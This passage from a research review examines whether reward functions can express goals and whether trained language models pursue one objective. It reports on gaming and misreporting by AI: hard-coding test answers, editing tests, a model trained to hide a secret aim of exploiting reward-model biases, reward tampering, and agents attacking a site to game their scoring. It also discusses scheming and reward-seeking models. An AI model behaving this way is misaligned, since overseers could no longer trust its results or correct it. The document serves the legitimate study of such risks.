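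The objection about dents depends on whether mixtures are available. Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger case with lexicographic goals, which rank objectives in strict priority. Suppose safety comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. For any finite weight on safety, a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small enough loss of safety, so a weighted sum gets some comparisons wrong. A large weight may still rank a fixed list of candidates correctly. For example, if safety scores come in steps of 0.01 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, any safety weight above 100 gives the right order.

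Developers can also try to write the priority into the reward for each response. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, uses a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If a response satisfies at least four primary items, its reward counts only the primary ones. Otherwise, it counts all nine. If each item is worth one point, a response that satisfies everything scores 5, while one that satisfies three primary items and all four secondary ones scores 7. The formula is a single reward, but it does not express the stated priority.

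Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if five axioms hold:

- Completeness: the preferences rank every pair of options, though they may rank them equally.
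- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

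*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode a goal that leaves some options incomparable, because such a goal violates completeness. Developers have such a goal if they have no view on how to trade honesty against kindness. Having no view is different from considering the two equally important.

Bowling and colleagues use a small decision problem to show that limits on an average can violate the independence and continuity axioms. The same can happen when developers choose a model, for example, if they want the most helpful option whose responses are safe at least 95% of the time.

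| Option | Helpfulness | Safe responses | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 96% | Yes |
| B | 80 | 94% | No |
| C | 20 | 100% | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 35 | 98% | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 50 | 97% | Yes |

The developers prefer A to B, but they prefer the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. No expected reward can produce this reversal. They could cause it unintentionally by adding easy prompts, which both models answer safely, to a safety test. Continuity also fails, because mixing any share of a less safe policy into one exactly at the safety limit makes it unacceptable.

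Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion for goals that depend only on the average of each reward. A single reward can reproduce such a goal's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the averages. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can reproduce strict priorities, maximizing the lowest average, maximizing the number of thresholds met, or maximizing one average subject to a limit on another. The theorem does not apply to every non-linear reward. For example, it does not cover OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, because the average product depends on more than the two separate averages.

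Skalse and Abate also prove a result about risk that matters less for language models. A cautious developer might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In general, rewards that depend only on the current state and action cannot express this caution. They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, and text generation has this shape because a model can reach each partial response in only one way. If the reward arrives once, at the end, a developer can replace it with its square root, which makes the guaranteed option worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66 on average.

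A reward for single responses still cannot express a goal about the policy as a whole. Suppose developers would accept a model that always uses British spelling or always uses American spelling, but not one that switches between prompts. If both acceptable models maximize the average reward, the two spellings must get the same reward on every prompt. A model that switches between them then maximizes the reward too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some goals have no suitable reward of the standard kind, and gives efficient algorithms for determining which goals do.

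Even the usual RLHF objective is not an expected reward, because it includes a KL penalty. In the first section's example at β = 1, the optimum mixes the two responses and scores higher than always giving either one, whereas a mixture's expected reward can never be higher than that of both policies it mixes. For the same reason, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes, every objective based on a single reward has an optimal policy with no randomness, while a goal with a limit may require randomness. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats weighted sums as one case in a larger family of objectives, which also includes matching a target distribution.

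Much of the dispute is about what it means for a reward to express a goal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes". There is nearly always a reward that makes the desired policy optimal, but for many goals no reward ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard of ranking all policies because training rarely finds the best one, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. A released model is a single policy with no ranking to check, so we can only apply the easier standard of making the policy optimal.

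### What makes a reward description informative?

A reward is informative about a model if it is much shorter than the model, if few other rewards fit equally well, and if it predicts behaviour in situations that nobody used to find it. The reward β·log(π/π₀) is not short, because we need the weights of both models to compute it. It also doesn't predict behaviour, because we have to run the model on a new prompt to learn what the reward implies for that prompt.

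"One point if the tests pass" is a much shorter description of a coding model, and we can use it to predict what the model will do. If the model maximizes this reward, it should edit the tests whenever that is easier than fixing the program, whereas a model that maximizes a reward for working programs should not. The two rewards may fit equally well on tasks where the model cannot edit the tests, so to tell them apart we would need a task where it can.

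MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure how well a reward predicts behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes these steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and the outcomes that the system might care about.
2. Propose a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.
3. For every level of average utility that a policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
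4. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual decisions, and measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does.

The third step allows for imperfect agents. For a single decision, the most random policies choose each option with probability proportional to exp(k·u), where u is its expected utility and k measures competence. This is the KL-regularized optimum when the initial model gives all options equal probability and β = 1/k.

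In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also predicts 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69, because the measure treats reliably bad performance as evidence of a goal too. The MEG is zero for a mouse that moves at random and for any system whose decisions cannot affect the outcome. Doubling the utility doesn't change the MEG, because halving k cancels it.

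If the utility function is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of possible functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG with both known and unknown utility functions in a grid of 40 squares, with a goal in one corner and a cliff beside the route. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured an optimal agent for each goal size. The score for the actual reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted its moves better than the actual reward did. A reward may therefore describe a system's behavior poorly even if the system maximizes it perfectly.

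The results depend heavily on the choice of outcomes. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for some utility function, which is the same trivial fit as before. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. Researchers could instead use outcomes in the world, such as whether a program works. MacDermott and colleagues also mention the alternative of penalizing complicated utility functions.

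MEG would still be difficult to apply to a large model because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation. MEG also measures prediction only in the situations tested, so a high score does not show that the same goal will predict behaviour elsewhere. Researchers could check this by fitting the utility function on one set of tasks and testing its predictions on another.

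The choice of outcomes matters especially for a model distilled from several specialists. Suppose a model meets an obstacle equally often in two settings, and can either stop and report it or go beyond its instructions to finish the task. It stops 90% of the time in the first setting and 10% of the time in the second. A fixed utility for finishing and for staying within instructions predicts the same rate in both settings, so its best fit is 50%, and MEG is zero. If the utility can depend on the setting, MEG rises to 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the outcomes when an agent gets its goal from an instruction. But if we keep adding details of the prompt and response to the outcomes, the utility function eventually takes as long to describe as the policy.

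## Does the final model behave as if it pursued one objective?

The claim that a model pursues an objective helps us predict its behavior, because the model should keep pursuing that objective when the situation changes. A reward chosen to fit the policy, such as β·log(π/π₀), doesn't help us predict what the model will do next. Some researchers infer a model's likely aims from its training process, and others measure the choices of finished models. Neither approach has yet shown that ordinary training on many rewards gives a model a single aim.

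### Turner's argument about reward

The simplest candidate for a single aim is reward itself. Alex Turner, who proved some of the theorems on power-seeking in the first section, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning will not by default produce a model that mainly pursues its reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. His argument covers policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, and runs roughly as follows:

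1. In these algorithms, reward is a number that scales an update to the weights. The network does not see this number when it acts.
2. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action.
3. Those computations are mostly about the task. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin acts on what it has learned about rubbish and bins.
4. Training can therefore strengthen a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward already influence what the system does.
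5. By the time a system understands its reward signal, it has other aims. It will avoid seizing the signal, because doing so would train those aims away.

Some algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the conditions these proofs require do not hold in practice. For example, a real agent cannot try every possible action, since some would destroy it.

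Turner argues that training selects for systems that pursue anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as for systems that pursue reward itself. In the maze with red doors, models that pursued doors, red things or reward would all score the same. Turner's argument is a reply to the common objection that training selects for high reward, so it should select for systems that pursue reward.

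Another objection is that the conclusion depends on the algorithm. A system that compares plans by their predicted reward and carries out the best one pursues reward. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This objection limits the scope of Turner's argument, but PPO and GRPO do not themselves make a language model search for high-reward plans when it answers.

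The claim that thoughts about reward come late is harder to defend for language models, because their pre-training data includes text about reinforcement learning. A model may already reason about how its answer will be scored when reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen that reasoning. Turner later conceded this. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it. He points to an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a version of Claude towards tampering with its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of trials.

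Turner also distinguishes reward optimization from finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to a set of tests. A model might hard-code answers to get reward, to appear successful, or out of learned habit, and we cannot tell which from the behaviour alone. If Turner is right, training in many environments should mostly leave a model with aims and habits tied to the tasks in each environment.

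### One grade behind every reward

The argument for a single aim starts from the fact that every reward grades the model's response, although a test suite, a safety classifier and a preference model measure different things. A model that predicts how its response will be graded, and then writes whatever will be graded best, can score well on all of them. A narrower aim such as "make the tests pass" helps only with code, and "be agreeable" helps mainly when the grader is a preference model. Adding reward signals may therefore make a single aim more likely, because the narrower aims get little reward in each new environment.

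Ajeya Cotra has called a model of this kind a sycophant, and Joe Carlsmith calls it a terminal training-gamer, meaning one that wants good scores for their own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops the idea with Mallen's behavioural selection model. This model treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, the pieces of reasoning inside a network that drive its choices. The patterns most likely to influence a deployed model are those whose actions in training lead to their own survival. Three kinds can do about equally well:

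- Fitness-seekers want to influence the deployed model's behaviour, or want something that leads to this, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run and seek that influence as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering users, that together earn high reward.

All three behave almost identically in training, so we can't tell from training scores which one we have, but they may behave very differently later. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a competent reward-seeker would find creative ways to get reward as new opportunities appeared, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently.

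Redwood Research bases its argument for fitness-seekers on simplicity. A single goal applies in every context, so training can reinforce it everywhere, whereas training reinforces a narrow habit only where the habit is useful. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs extra reasoning about why being selected serves that goal. Training may gradually remove this reasoning if it never changes what the model does. Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

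Learned habits may be enough to explain the model's behavior. A model trained in 21 environments has to recognize a coding task in order to do it, and a habit of making tests pass can then produce the behavior without the model representing a grade. A model that seeks high grades also has to predict what the grader will reward. The simplicity argument doesn't settle which of these is simpler for a network to learn, because that is an empirical question.

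Graders also disagree, so the same aim can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. One grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so guessing scores 0.3 on average. A stricter grader also takes away 1 point for a wrong answer, so guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Declining to answer scores 0 with both. A grade-seeker should guess if it estimates the chance of facing the stricter grader at below 43%, and otherwise decline. We would need to know which grader it expects to predict its behaviour. In deployment there may be no grader, and Redwood Research accepts that it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do then. It might act as if it were still in training.

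A model could also seek more than one kind of grade, such as the highest total reward for the whole task or the highest return for its current action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, usually discounted for delay. Suppose a model can get 3 points now or 5 points one step later, and the algorithm halves a reward for each step of delay. Waiting gives the higher total, but taking the 3 points gives the higher return because the 5 points count as 2.5. Redwood Research also describes models that seek to be deployed and would give up reward to achieve it.

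Redwood Research suggests looking for reward-seekers with "honest tests". Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its weights and training in an isolated container, then see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. If it believes the offer, a model that cares only about its current reward has no reason to refuse. If developers train against the results, the model may learn to distrust such offers.

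Some current systems seem to pay attention to graders. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation was scored. But *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that explaining an AI's motives by selection in training leaves out how those motives change when the AI reflects on them, which might turn out to be the main cause.

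### A model trained to please reward models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the set-up. The model learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that they rate recipes more highly when they include chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these biases.

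Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit some of the biases and held out the others for testing. The model exploited held-out biases too. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not lead a model to add colour words to Spanish answers, so separate habits would not explain this result. A general aim of getting high scores from reward models does explain it, if the model also believes that they give higher scores to Spanish answers with colour words.

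*Diff Mining* found a trace of this belief by comparing the fine-tuned model's next-token scores with those of another model. Colour words stood out on Spanish text, matching one of the held-out biases. This is weaker evidence of an aim, because learning about the bias could raise the scores of colour words even if the model never tries to exploit it.

The experiment shows that a model can acquire something like the aim in the common-grade argument and apply it to new cases. The researchers produced that aim on purpose, so we can't infer how often ordinary training on many rewards would produce one.

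### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences in finished models without assuming what those preferences were. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

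P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random preferences would form cycles in 25% of triples. The largest models also chose their highest-utility option on more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes.

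A model can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing an aim. One that preferred outcomes in alphabetical order, for example, would have no cycles in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues' method also hides one kind of inconsistency. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute that a single ranking is enough to predict a model's preferences. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

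If a model has one ranking and equally noisy judgements of every item, and A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Nearly every combination of model and task tested broke this rule by more than chance would explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

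This test does not rule out the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, because their formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. The rule fails even though there is only one ranking. The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B is harder to explain, because under either formula the option with the higher mean should win more than half the time.

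Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings, treating each answer as if the model had picked one of several rankings at random. On the car dilemmas, it took the equivalent of 3.9 rankings to describe GPT-OSS 20B's answers, 2.6 to describe human answers, and one to describe Gemma 4 31B's. In most cases, the mixtures predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did.

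Extra rankings do not always reflect conflicting values. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations took about three rankings, even though population is a factual matter. Two of those rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the dominant one put it forty-first. A single ranking on one subject also does not imply a single ranking on others, since describing Gemma 4 31B's answers about jokes took about three.

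The car dilemmas also show how models settle conflicts between moral principles. In the human answers, the main ranking accounted for 59% of comparisons and favored vulnerable people, such as children and pregnant women. Another ranking accounted for 26% and favored doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4 31B's ranking resembled only the main human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The older Gemma 3 12B's resembled neither, and the overall rankings of the two Gemma models had a correlation of 0.06.

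*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of a model's preferences stays relatively stable but their intensity does not. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem when models estimated how much a person would pay for things. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that makes a person indifferent to swapping them, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers.

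### The same choice in different contexts

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models faced the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. This makes it risky to generalize from a rate measured in one context, such as the roughly ten American lives that Mazeika and colleagues found GPT-4o would trade for one Japanese life.

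In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "vibes" and how democratic they were. The researchers compared each pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a significant shift in 37% of these 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted in 33 of its 60 comparisons and Llama 3.1 8B in 15, so a more capable model can still have preferences that change with context.

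These shifts are evidence against a fixed set of preferences about the world. They are compatible with the common-grade argument, because the choices that earn a good grade may differ between a vlog script and a news article.

### Preferred outcomes and effort

If a model pursues the outcomes it prefers, it should work harder when good work would bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

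The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared pairs of entries without seeing these promises. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse work on request.

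| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong urging to do well or no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to do well made a clear difference in 25. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, but they did not ignore such promises altogether, since a promise to fund something harmful made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In 2025 work they cite, models often endorsed one position and acted against it.

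A model that seeks good grades would try to win no matter what the sponsor funded, which fits the result for preferred outcomes. But it also should not need urging, unless the urging changes its prediction of what the judges want. Urging may have had this effect, since the urged incident reports were about 66 words longer on average and the judges tended to prefer longer ones. The experiment is strong evidence against treating a ranking of outcomes as a set of goals, but we cannot tell from it whether models seek good grades.

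### Changing one value and watching the others

A developer who changes one value in a model may shift others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured this with 29,568 combinations of scenario, value and action, based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. They asked four models to judge the actions before and after an intervention on one value. Most interventions only added examples to the prompt. Chen and Shen changed the weights of only one model, Qwen3-4B, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a method that trains directly on preferred and rejected responses.

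Their "tax" measures how strongly shifts in different values correlate across scenarios, and the published figures range from 0.09 to 0.16. The printed formula cannot give less than 1, because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the published figures presumably leave those correlations out. If the rest of the formula is correct, the typical correlation between two different values is only about 0.03 to 0.05.

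This tax is also only weakly linked to the intended change. When Chen and Shen used DPO to make the model value power less, the tax was already 0.122 at the first checkpoint, although the target value had barely moved. By the last checkpoint, the target value had moved 0.109 in the intended direction and the tax had risen to 0.158. Supervised fine-tuning moved the target value in the wrong direction at four of the six checkpoints, even though the paper's discussion credits it with the higher gain.

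Stronger correlations between values would not show that the model has a single aim. The values might be correlated because one aim governs them, or because the training examples for one value also contain language associated with the others.

### Would an aim survive averaging or distillation?

Even if reinforcement learning gives a specialist model a single aim, developers may then average its weights with those of other models or distil it into a student model. The specialist's graders do not select the resulting model, so the common-grade argument does not directly apply to it. No experiment has yet settled whether a hidden aim survives averaging or distillation.

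Suppose a specialist with a hidden aim exploits a grader's bias on 90% of the relevant prompts, and a specialist without the aim does so on 10%. An exact geometric mixture of six equally weighted specialists, as described in the section on merging, would exploit the bias on 19% of those prompts if one specialist has the aim, 50% if three do, and 90% if all six do. This suggests that averaging might dilute an aim that only one specialist has and preserve one that they all share. If the common-grade argument is right, specialists trained on very different rewards could still share an aim. They could also share one inherited from the same initial model.

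Weight averaging only approximates this mixture, and it may weaken an aim more than the calculation suggests. Acting on an aim may require both a belief about graders and a tendency to use that belief. If the strength of the behaviour is proportional to the product of the two, and averaging halves each, the behaviour falls to a quarter of its original strength.

In distillation, a teacher with an aim and a teacher with a set of habits provide the same training signal if they give the same probabilities on every training prompt. The student could therefore learn habits from a teacher that has an aim, or the reverse. When several teachers cover different kinds of prompt, the student may also copy an aim-driven behaviour on coding tasks without learning to apply it in conversation.

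Researchers could test this with the model that Marks and colleagues built. They could average its weights with those of its initial model in different proportions, or distil it into a clean student using prompts unrelated to the held-out biases, and then measure how often the new model exploits the trained and the held-out biases. If only the habits survive, the new model should still exploit the trained biases but not the held-out ones. For a fair test, the new model must retain the information that the held-out biases exist, because without it the model could still have the aim but fail to exploit those biases.
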